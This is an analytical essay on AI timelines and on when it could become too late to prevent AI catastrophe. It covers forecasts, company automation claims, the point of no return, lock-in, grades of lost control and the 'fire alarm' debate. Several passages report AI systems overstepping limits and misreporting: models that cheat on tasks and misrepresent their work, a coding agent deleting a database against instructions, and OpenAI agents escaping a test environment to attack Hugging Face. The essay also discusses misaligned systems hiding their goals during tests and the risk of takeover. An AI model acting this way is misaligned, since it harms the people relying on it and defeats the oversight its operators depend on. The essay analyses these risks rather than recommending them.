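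The forecasts for the other milestones are older. In April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028, and the group's August forecasts were only slightly earlier. The November forecast implies an even earlier date for an automated coder, because an AI that could replace a company's researchers would also have to write their code. The original scenario placed a superintelligent AI researcher in late 2027. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that the group expected superintelligence around 2034, a date it calculated when it still expected autonomous AI research in the early 2030s.

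These dates depend heavily on judgements for which the forecasters have little evidence. Until August, they extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the length they thought an automated coder would need. In April, Kokotajlo cut that length from three years of skilled work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to estimate how many times as fast a company's engineers work with AI, subtract one, and extend the growth of the remainder. If an engineer works 1.5 times as fast today, successive doublings of the remainder would raise that to 2, 3, 5 and 9 times. This measure is more clearly connected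 to the milestone, although the forecasters must still decide how large a speed-up an automated coder would provide.

Some readers who share the group's concern think its dates are too early. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Without a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028.

The second claim in this argument is that progress in AI research would spread to other fields. thezvi expects this to happen quickly, because a superhuman AI researcher could build the AI that automates the remaining white-collar work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI able to replace human research labour in general would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Chan and colleagues caution that an AI agent can quickly test whether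 a change to AI software works better, while an advance in biology may depend on experiments that are slow, expensive and hard to interpret. An AI that was superhuman at AI research might therefore take longer to become a superhuman biologist than the table suggests. This claim matters as much as the first, because 25-fold progress in AI research would be far less consequential if most of it stayed within that field.

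### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have reached

The companies measure their progress against milestones they set themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks. OpenAI's fuller definition requires tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

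Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead". By the company's definition, quoted in Fortune, Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people still supervise. The share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

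Both companies measured themselves, and both might gain customers and investors by appearing to be ahead. Their definitions also differ too much to rank the companies. OpenAI reports the length of the tasks its system can do, while Anthropic reports the share of the work that Claude leads. OpenAI could meet its definition with a system its staff rarely used, and Anthropic's index could rise because Claude led many short tasks.

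If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, one task after another, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the tasks that people lead, or lower, because people have to check Claude's work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to make their own estimate of the speed-up.

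Anthropic's own figures show that automating coding is far from automating all of research. AI systems were already writing over 80 per cent of its approved code in May, but in August it credited Claude with leading 26 per cent of its research and development. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people at the leading companies were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the huge computing systems that train new models that month. In the terms of *AI 2027*, the companies seem much closer to having an automated coder than a superhuman AI researcher.

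### The warning of September 2026

Chan and colleagues published the best-known statement of this view, a paper on automating AI research, on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

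They judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They also point out that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. The authors expect much more automation over the next few years and think full automation in that time is plausible enough to take seriously.

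Their nearest-term forecast is that by mid-2028 AI will automate AI research projects that last months. They call this a tentative extrapolation from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every three months since 2024. But those horizons assume a 50 per cent success rate. At that rate, a three-month project handed to AI would be as likely to fail as to succeed, so the forecast depends on either more reliable systems or a way to catch failures early.

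A second estimate concerns the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would match the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The frontier companies now employ a few thousand. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the developer uses all this capacity for research and none for its customers.

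Chan and colleagues then ask how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. They start from an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Given their central figures for the returns to research effort, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be at least ten times as fast as today. The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, and the calculation assumes that returns stay high and that no other obstacle appears. Chan and colleagues warn that the evidence on returns is limited. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that the most extreme form of runaway growth is harder to achieve than such economic models suggest.

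The paper ends by warning that the "window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins. One reason is that if a legislature needed two years to pass a law, AI could make ten or more years' worth of progress before the law took effect. The explosion might also be well under way before legislators heard of it, because companies use their newest systems internally first.

The other reasons would apply even to a government that could act quickly. As people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to find and fix its faults. Badly aligned AI systems could pass their flaws on to their successors or escape from the environments meant to contain them. Courts, rival companies and other states could no longer restrain an actor that vastly outthought them. An intelligence explosion could also turn a small lead into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might attack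 first.

None of this would follow automatically. Chan and colleagues allow that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it did so generally, which would give society more time. AI could also speed up safety research, and rivals might catch up quickly enough to preserve the balance of power. Chan and colleagues say that the window "may" close, and the strength of that warning depends on which of their reasons applies. If the problem is a shortage of time, people can still pause the research if they have prepared a way to do it, but a pause may come too late if AI systems are already running outside their operators' control.

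The authors therefore want governments to act now. They propose requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated and how fast their systems are improving, and suggest that governments consider limiting that rate of improvement. Many of the necessary legal and physical safeguards take years to establish. If one of them takes three years and an intelligence explosion is two years away, it is already too late to have that safeguard ready in time, even though no developer has yet reached the decisive stage.

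## The view that it can be too late before any milestone is reached

People can lose the chance to prevent a disaster well before it happens, and perhaps before AI reaches any stage on the usual scales. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argued this in 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover*, where he defined the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He thought it might come years before milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AGI or a doubling of the world economy in four years.

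Kokotajlo was thinking about career planning. Suppose a student expects AI systems to take political control in 2035 and chooses training that ends in 2032, expecting to have three years for useful work. If nobody can change the outcome after 2031, the student will qualify a year too late, even though AI systems do not yet govern anything.

### Kokotajlo's three examples

In the first example, a developer has built a superhuman AGI but keeps it confined because nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend). Rivals will soon build and release their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The developer's only way to oppose their systems is to use its own, which is no safer. Kokotajlo considers the outcome already decided, even though the rivals' AGI might need years to conquer the world.

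More time to persuade rivals of the danger would not always be enough to stop a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Their best choices depend on the gap between their capabilities and on the risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both may race even though they expect the race to end in ruin, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more. In other cases, both would prefer a joint pause, but each worries that the other would exploit it. Pausing is a state's best choice regardless of what its rival does only when the risk is above a certain level. Rivals who already accepted the danger might therefore still race unless each could check that the other had stopped.

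In Kokotajlo's second example, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and begun to drive a slow takeoff, although none of them is AGI. Their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe, but they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. The people worried about the risk wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

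In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Powerful factions dominate the attention of governments and AI projects because they have more money and data, and so better persuasion tools. AI risk has become such a tribal subject that neither governments nor AI projects will take it seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the community trying to reduce the risk might also break up or become worse at finding the truth.

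In the second and third examples, governments could still shut the systems down but are unwilling to, which seems to fall short of a strict point of no return. Kokotajlo's definition avoids this difficulty by referring to a particular group. For people trying to reduce the risk, a government that will not listen is as much of an obstacle as a machine that cannot be switched off. But a government's position is easier to change than a machine's design, and a serious accident or an election might restore the lost influence.

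The situation in the first example is harder to reverse because so little time remains to change course. However, the developer in that example has already built a superhuman AGI, so that world has passed the most important milestones on Morris and colleagues' scale. A way back is easiest to imagine in the examples that come before every milestone. These examples give good reason to think that people's influence can shrink early, but weaker reason to think that they could never regain it.

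### Ord's time of action

Kokotajlo supported his conclusion with a remark that Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, made in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord was explaining his estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of losing its long-term potential this century, through extinction, an irrevocable collapse of civilisation or something similar. He included cases such as climate change, where the worst effects might arrive long after people could have prevented them, so he wanted to focus on "the time of action" rather than the time of the event.

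Ord's clearest case is an asteroid on course for Earth. The critical date is the last one on which people could start a deflection programme, or start storing enough food, and still finish in time. By his definition, the existential catastrophe happens on that date because humanity loses its potential then, even though the asteroid has not yet killed anyone.

An asteroid is a much simpler case than AI because astronomers can calculate when it will arrive, but even an asteroid has more than one critical date. According to Ord, the known deflection methods do not work on asteroids large enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid ten kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of a one-kilometre asteroid, so it is about a thousand times harder to push off course. A programme to deflect it by known methods would fail no matter how early it began, but a programme to store food might still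 save many people.

### Too late for which intervention?

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, but that the essay treated it as a fact about the world. The reader gave the example of trying to catch a falling ball in a net. Without air resistance, the ball's speed increases by 9.8 metres per second every second. A net that can stop the ball at up to 19.6 metres per second works for the first two seconds of the fall, and a net that can stop it at twice that speed works for the first four, so when it becomes too late to catch the ball depends on which net is available.

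The reader also thought that influence was too complicated to disappear on an identifiable day, although a historian could date a takeover. A pessimist could say that people lost some influence in 1960, when leading scientists did not drop their other work to study the problem, and some when OpenAI was founded.

Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had already tied the point of no return to a "we" in the essay. He also meant to measure any loss against the influence people have now, so earlier losses do not count. This avoids having to look for the point of no return ever further back in history, but it makes the answer depend on when someone asks. Suppose influence falls by a tenth each year. Someone measuring from 2020 would find nearly half of it gone by 2026 (1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47), while someone who started afresh every January would never see a loss of more than a tenth. Kokotajlo had allowed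 in the essay that influence might fade over several years, and that this might already have begun.

The objection leaves his practical advice intact and makes it more precise. For any one intervention:

latest useful start = date of harm − time the intervention needs

Suppose that the harm would come in December 2029. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Intervention | Time needed | Latest useful start |
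|---|---|---|
| Train a new safety researcher | 60 months | December 2024 |
| Negotiate a treaty and bring it into force | 24 months | December 2027 |
| Prepare for a shutdown, then carry it out | 19 months | May 2028 |
| Carry out a shutdown already prepared | 1 month | November 2029 |

Different people therefore face different points of no return for the same harm. In January 2028, a diplomat whose only tool is a treaty is already too late, while a company head who can switch off the dangerous system still has nearly two years. A government with no AI companies of its own might depend entirely on the treaty, so it could lose its influence while its neighbour still had plenty. A student who began a five-year course in 2026 would already have been too late, because they would not finish until 2031.

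The last two rows differ only in preparation. A government that has already spent 18 months passing the necessary law and locating the relevant data centres can wait until November 2029 to act. An unprepared government must start by May 2028, though it might believe that it can also wait until November 2029. Preparation therefore moves a point of no return later, and a government can prepare before deciding whether it will ever want a shutdown.

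The time an intervention needs may also change. In Kokotajlo's second example, opposition grows as more people profit from AI. If a treaty needs 24 months when talks begin in December 2026, and every month of delay adds half a month, talks must begin by August 2027, when the treaty would need 28 months. That is four months earlier than in the table. A frightening accident could instead shorten the time needed. If it fell to nine months, governments could begin as late as March 2029. Ord expects such near misses to alert people to the dangers. That is partly why he puts the risk to humanity this century at one in six, rather than the one in three he would estimate if people mostly kept ignoring the dangers.

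No one knows when the harm would occur, either. Suppose it is equally likely to come in December 2027, December 2029 or December 2031, and a treaty takes 24 months to put in place. A treaty begun by December 2025 would be in time in all three cases, one begun in 2026 or 2027 in two of them, and one begun in 2028 or 2029 in only one. With more possible dates, each drop in that chance is smaller, and the chance falls more gradually to zero. There may then be no day on which it clearly becomes too late, even though each month of delay makes success less likely.

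Acting early also has a disadvantage, because people know less about the danger then. A treaty negotiated in 2027 might limit the size of training runs, but the harm might come from systems that don't need large runs. The formula gives the last date on which an intervention could work, which may not be the best date to begin.

### What could make a loss permanent

People who miss a deadline for preventing a harm might still repair the harm later, so writers who believe in a point of no return need to explain what would prevent that repair.

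One explanation is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The advantage can also lapse, as the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 did. It is debatable whether the United States had enough bombs to dominate the world, but it did not try, and the first Soviet test ended the monopoly. Such an advantage becomes permanent only if its holder uses it to stop everyone else from catching up.

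According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who favour a race to superintelligence expect the first developer to gain such an advantage because automated research would let it pull away from the rest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether any level of AI is decisive in itself. Suppose AI progresses through numbered levels. A country at level 10 may be able to dominate one at level 5 but not one at level 9, in which case its advantage depends on the size of its lead. The lead may stay small if more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, or if competitors steal the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and have the skill to use them.

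Theft would lower the risk of reaching a point of no return because one country dominates the rest, but it would raise the risk of reaching one because rivals are close behind a cautious developer, as in Kokotajlo's first example.

The second explanation is lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue for it in *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022, according to Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page). Past regimes changed partly because their rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and later generations reinterpreted the founding texts. AGI could remove these causes of change. A computer can store a detailed description of a set of values and correct any copying errors, and AI systems with those values could run institutions without ageing or being replaced by successors who disagreed. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such institutions could pursue their original goals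 for millions of years, perhaps trillions, if they had enough power to defend themselves. This claim is about what AGI would make technically possible, not how likely anyone is to do it.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because societies formed in it might remain stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists this possibility, known as lock-in, among the weakest parts of his argument and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". But a loss can matter greatly without lasting that long. If AI kept a dictatorship in power for sixty years, it would not be permanent in Karnofsky's sense, but most adults alive at the start would never see it end.

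### Grades of lost control

People can also lose control to the AI systems themselves, and they may be able to recover it. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a 2025 report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues grade such losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people are affected and how badly, and persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm.

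Their lowest grade, deviation, covers failures that people can contain easily, such as when an AI coding system deleted a company's entire database after its user had told it to change nothing. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but still possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. The border between deviation and bounded loss lies at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure Stix and colleagues adapted from a threshold the US government used for national-level cyberattacks.

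A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict, and all four strict scenarios ended in human extinction. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. For a time, people have no clear way to regain control, but they eventually take the systems offline and slowly recover, so they had not passed a point of no return.

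The grading is useful because it separates a large loss from a permanent one. However, the scenarios contained too little detail to measure persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both scales. An irreversible event that did little economic damage would therefore get a low score for persistence. They also leave out human disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over society without any single catastrophe, because its outcome is so uncertain.

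Stix and colleagues take a similar view of timing to Kokotajlo's. They call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because it may be hard to identify when people lose control, especially in advance. They expect society to enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction, and they think it very unlikely that society would avoid a trigger indefinitely. Even if the chance of a trigger were 2 per cent a year, one would be slightly more likely than not within 35 years (1 − 0.98³⁵ = 0.51).

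People can still leave a state of vulnerability by withdrawing the systems' permissions, so it is not yet a point of no return. It could become one if people came to rely on the systems so heavily that they no longer dared to do this.

### Altman's event horizon

In June 2025, Sam Altman began his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can escape. Taken literally, the sentence means that humanity has passed a point of no return. If so, there should be some option that people once had and have now lost.

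Altman lists work still to be done and does not name a point of no return. He says developers must solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, while society decides on the broad limits within which people may use it. All of this assumes that the outcome is still open. He also writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit" and that progress follows "one smooth curve", which does not sound much like crossing a boundary.

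Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. People might still be able to stop after crossing that threshold. Altman claimed only this about self-improvement: existing tools would help researchers build better AI systems. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", distinct from an AI that updates its own code without help.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that the essay tried to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. The two men disagree about how much danger there is, but neither treats the matter as closed. A bad default is a reason for alarm only if people can still do something about it.

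Altman went further in July 2026, when he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, responded that the models had been trying to complete a task that people had given them, and had not set their own goals or become able to sustain themselves (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). OpenAI could also still shut them down. Developers paused some of their training later that summer, so pausing was still possible more than a year after Altman declared the horizon passed.

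Some narrower options may well be gone. OpenAI probably cannot prevent superintelligence by stopping its own research, because several rivals could continue. No one can undo the discoveries behind models such as GPT-4, which Altman says were hard-won and "will take us very far". Governments can still restrict the chips and data centres that developers need, but since well before June 2025 they have been unable to rely on nobody knowing how to use them.

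## The view that the threshold will give no agreed warning

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event will convince everyone AGI is close before it is running, because people will always be able to dispute the signs. Many people who accept that time could run out early still plan to wait for such an event, after which they expect everyone to agree to act.

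He chose the comparison with a fire alarm because he thinks an alarm creates common knowledge, even though it is poor evidence of fire. Most alarms are false, and smoke coming from under a door is a better reason to think that something is burning. But when an alarm sounds, everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can walk out without worrying that they look foolish.

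### The smoke-filled room

This account of alarms rests on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let in white smoke through a wall vent. The results appear in textbooks from Macmillan and from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
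|---|---|
| one student | 75% |
| three students | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |
| one student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98 per cent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

Psychologists call the usual explanation pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so each sees two calm people and concludes that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky mainly blames embarrassment. He says people think they are unsure about the fire when they are really afraid of looking silly.

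The students who stayed gave Latané and Darley a different explanation, saying they had not thought it was a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested that it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They also claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. The presence of others may therefore affect what people believe about a danger as well as what they dare to do about it. An alarm that makes worry socially acceptable would help people who are only embarrassed, but people who have concluded that there is no danger need better evidence.

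Crowds do act when the danger is plain. CNM's textbook describes a 2011 review of more than 100 studies, which confirmed that people help less when others are present but found that the difference was smaller when the need for help was obvious. Skeptoid, a podcast, describes a study of public fights caught on video, in which a bystander stepped in about 90 per cent of the time, and more often when more people were around. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the signs of AGI staying ambiguous.

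### Why the signs might stay ambiguous

His first reason is that even inventors have misjudged how close they were to success. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave in 1908.

The two cases from nuclear physics are weaker. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, similarly recalled that Fermi put the chance of one at about 10 per cent. But events with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happen, so one success does not show that Fermi judged badly. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits he kept no citation.

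In 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine." Yudkowsky presents this as a remark about fission, but nobody discovered fission until 1938. Rutherford was talking about the methods of his day, in which physicists bombarded atoms with particles and used far more energy than they released. He was right that those methods would not produce useful energy, but he was wrong about what would replace them.

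All these examples come from technologies that arrived soon after someone doubted them. A fair count would also include the many times when people said "decades away" and were correct. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that a researcher who cannot see how to build something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is no guide to the date.

He gives further reasons to distrust such feelings in the case of AI. Progress depends on the people who know most, and others may not know what those people have found. While Fermi's reactor was running in Chicago, a physicist outside the project could still have thought such a reactor was decades away. Tools also improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimates that a computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week almost anything that the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012. Researchers at the frontier don't notice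 their work getting easier, because companies pay them to attempt whatever current tools can barely manage.

Experts may also predict dates without any real model of future progress. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no program would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50 or 60 per cent, and within months a paper reported about 70.

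Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers. On average, they expected it to take 121 years for machines to have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A randomly chosen group, asked about every task instead, said 44 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers were giving numbers they had no way to estimate. One reader of his essay suggested instead that the first group, having already given dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs, may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent. Under either explanation, the wording or order of the questions changed the forecast by 77 years.

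When AI does something impressive, people can always say that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thinks this was largely true of chess, which Deep Blue won in 1997 with techniques that did not generalise. He thinks it was less true of Go, where AlphaGo used more general methods, but he could not prove that to anyone who disagreed. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an introductory article, suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that general reasoning would soon follow. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in 2025, and researchers still disagreed about how near AGI was.

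Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who waits to feel certain will act too late to help much, if at all. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once, or at least work out what to start and when.

### Safe on the first attempt

Even a warning that everyone accepted might leave developers unable to make AI safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that they must succeed on the first attempt that counts. The argument has four main premises:

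1. Some future AI system will be able to take control from people permanently.
2. If that system has the wrong goals, it will do so, and nobody will be able to correct it and try again.
3. Until then, developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take control.
4. Methods that work on those weaker systems may fail on the stronger one.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. Engineers still land probes successfully because they understand conditions in space well enough to imitate many of them on Earth. The first three premises explain why a failure would be permanent. The argument depends most on the fourth, because if the lessons from weaker systems did carry over, having only one attempt would matter much less.

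If a system behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3 per cent of the time. A system that misbehaved more often would probably have been caught (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this estimate applies only under the conditions of the tests, and none of them gave the system a real chance to take control. A system with the wrong goals might behave well in tests because it would lose if it rebelled too soon.

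The best reply is that the gap may be small. If each version is only slightly more capable than the last, the final safe version will closely resemble the first dangerous one. A badly aligned system might also overestimate itself, try too early and reveal the problem. The argument is therefore strongest if automated research produces a large jump in capability between one round of tests and the next. The fourth premise is also only that the methods *may* fail. That is a good reason for caution, but the prediction in the book's title needs a further argument that they almost certainly will.

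### Whether people need an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, has no firm view on whether AGI will have a fire alarm. She doubts that people need one, since even fires don't really have alarms of the kind Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm also went off. The person alone in the room got up to investigate, while people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant. Some diners reportedly wanted to finish meals they had paid for, although they could see the smoke and hear the alarms.

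Grace thinks alarms mostly work in more ordinary ways. They wake people up and make an unbearable noise, and in schools and offices someone in authority insists that everyone leave. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides a hunch.

Without an alarm, concern usually grows through conversation. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another says yes, and a third goes to look. Each makes it a little less embarrassing for the next to speak. Grace thinks this is how people began to act on damage to the ozone layer. A small group of worried scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Worries about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few scientists and led to a conference on safety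 rules, though other scientists objected until the end.

A commenter on the forum version of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* argued that people rarely coordinate well before a disaster, citing COVID-19, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The ozone layer and recombinant DNA are counterexamples, but neither involved companies and states racing for something as valuable as AGI. Grace suspects that the moment for coordinated action on AI will come too late.

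The two writers therefore disagree less about the danger than about what someone who doubts it is near should do. Yudkowsky would tell a person who thinks AGI is probably distant to start work now, because the uncertainty will never go away. Grace would tell the same person to keep weighing the evidence, and to allow for the pressure people feel to look calm.

### How often technologies jump

Concern can build through conversation only if progress is slow enough. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

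The researchers examined 38 trends. They found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead, and 12 of the trends (32 per cent) had at least one jump of that size. The true rate for similar technologies is probably lower, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They found no jump of even ten years in either of the two AI trends, chess program strength and image recognition accuracy.

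*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, the most dramatic of which was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

Some of the jumps were predictable. The time needed to send a weapon across the Atlantic fell abruptly in 1957, when the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile must travel extremely fast to go that far, so the first one to do so was bound to be much faster than any aircraft. Grace points out that someone who had followed the steady rise in rocket speeds could have predicted this. AI might likewise improve steadily and still have a sudden effect once it is good enough to do some job without help.

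These findings make it seem less likely that AGI will arrive without visible progress toward it. They do not refute Yudkowsky, because the study measured how smoothly machines improved, and his argument is about whether people would agree on what the improvement meant. Chess programs improved very smoothly, and people still disagreed about whether Deep Blue had brought AGI any closer.

### The summer of 2026

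METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. Employees of AI companies then called for restraint in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve AI more slowly, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). President Trump refused to slow down. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and his administration encouraged the companies to police themselves.

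This was arguably an alarm. In 2017, Yudkowsky expected that the heads of major AI research groups would still be ridiculing fears of catastrophe when AGI was nearly complete. By September 2026, the head of a leading AI company was voicing such fears himself, so an employee or politician who did the same could hardly look eccentric. Some people changed their behaviour. One software engineer, whose employer had told them to stop writing code by hand, cited the break-in in *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026) as one of their reasons for taking up advocacy and planning to quadruple their donations to AI safety.

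The argument against treating these events as an agreed warning is that people disagreed about what they meant. The analyst Brian Jackson saw the attack as only the work of models pursuing an assigned task. Amodei and Trump drew opposite conclusions about whether to slow down. Even the engineer called the decision a personal alarm and doubted there would be an obvious moment for everyone to act together.

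Anthropic's own progress was also open to dispute. In its report of 5 November, METR warned that the company's doubled pace might apply only to well-specified tasks. For commercial and safety reasons, Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders had to trust METR's judgement. Yudkowsky had predicted that people outside the leading project would be in roughly this position.

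*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes an alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face was much closer to a warning shot. It showed that existing systems could do harm, but someone could be frightened by it and still think AGI was decades away, so by Yudkowsky's definition there was no fire alarm in 2026.

It did bring the kind of gradual escalation Grace described, which counts against his expectation that opinion would stay much the same until very near the end. He could answer that the end is now near, since he allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI. But nobody can check that answer until AGI arrives or fails to, which is too late for the result to be useful.

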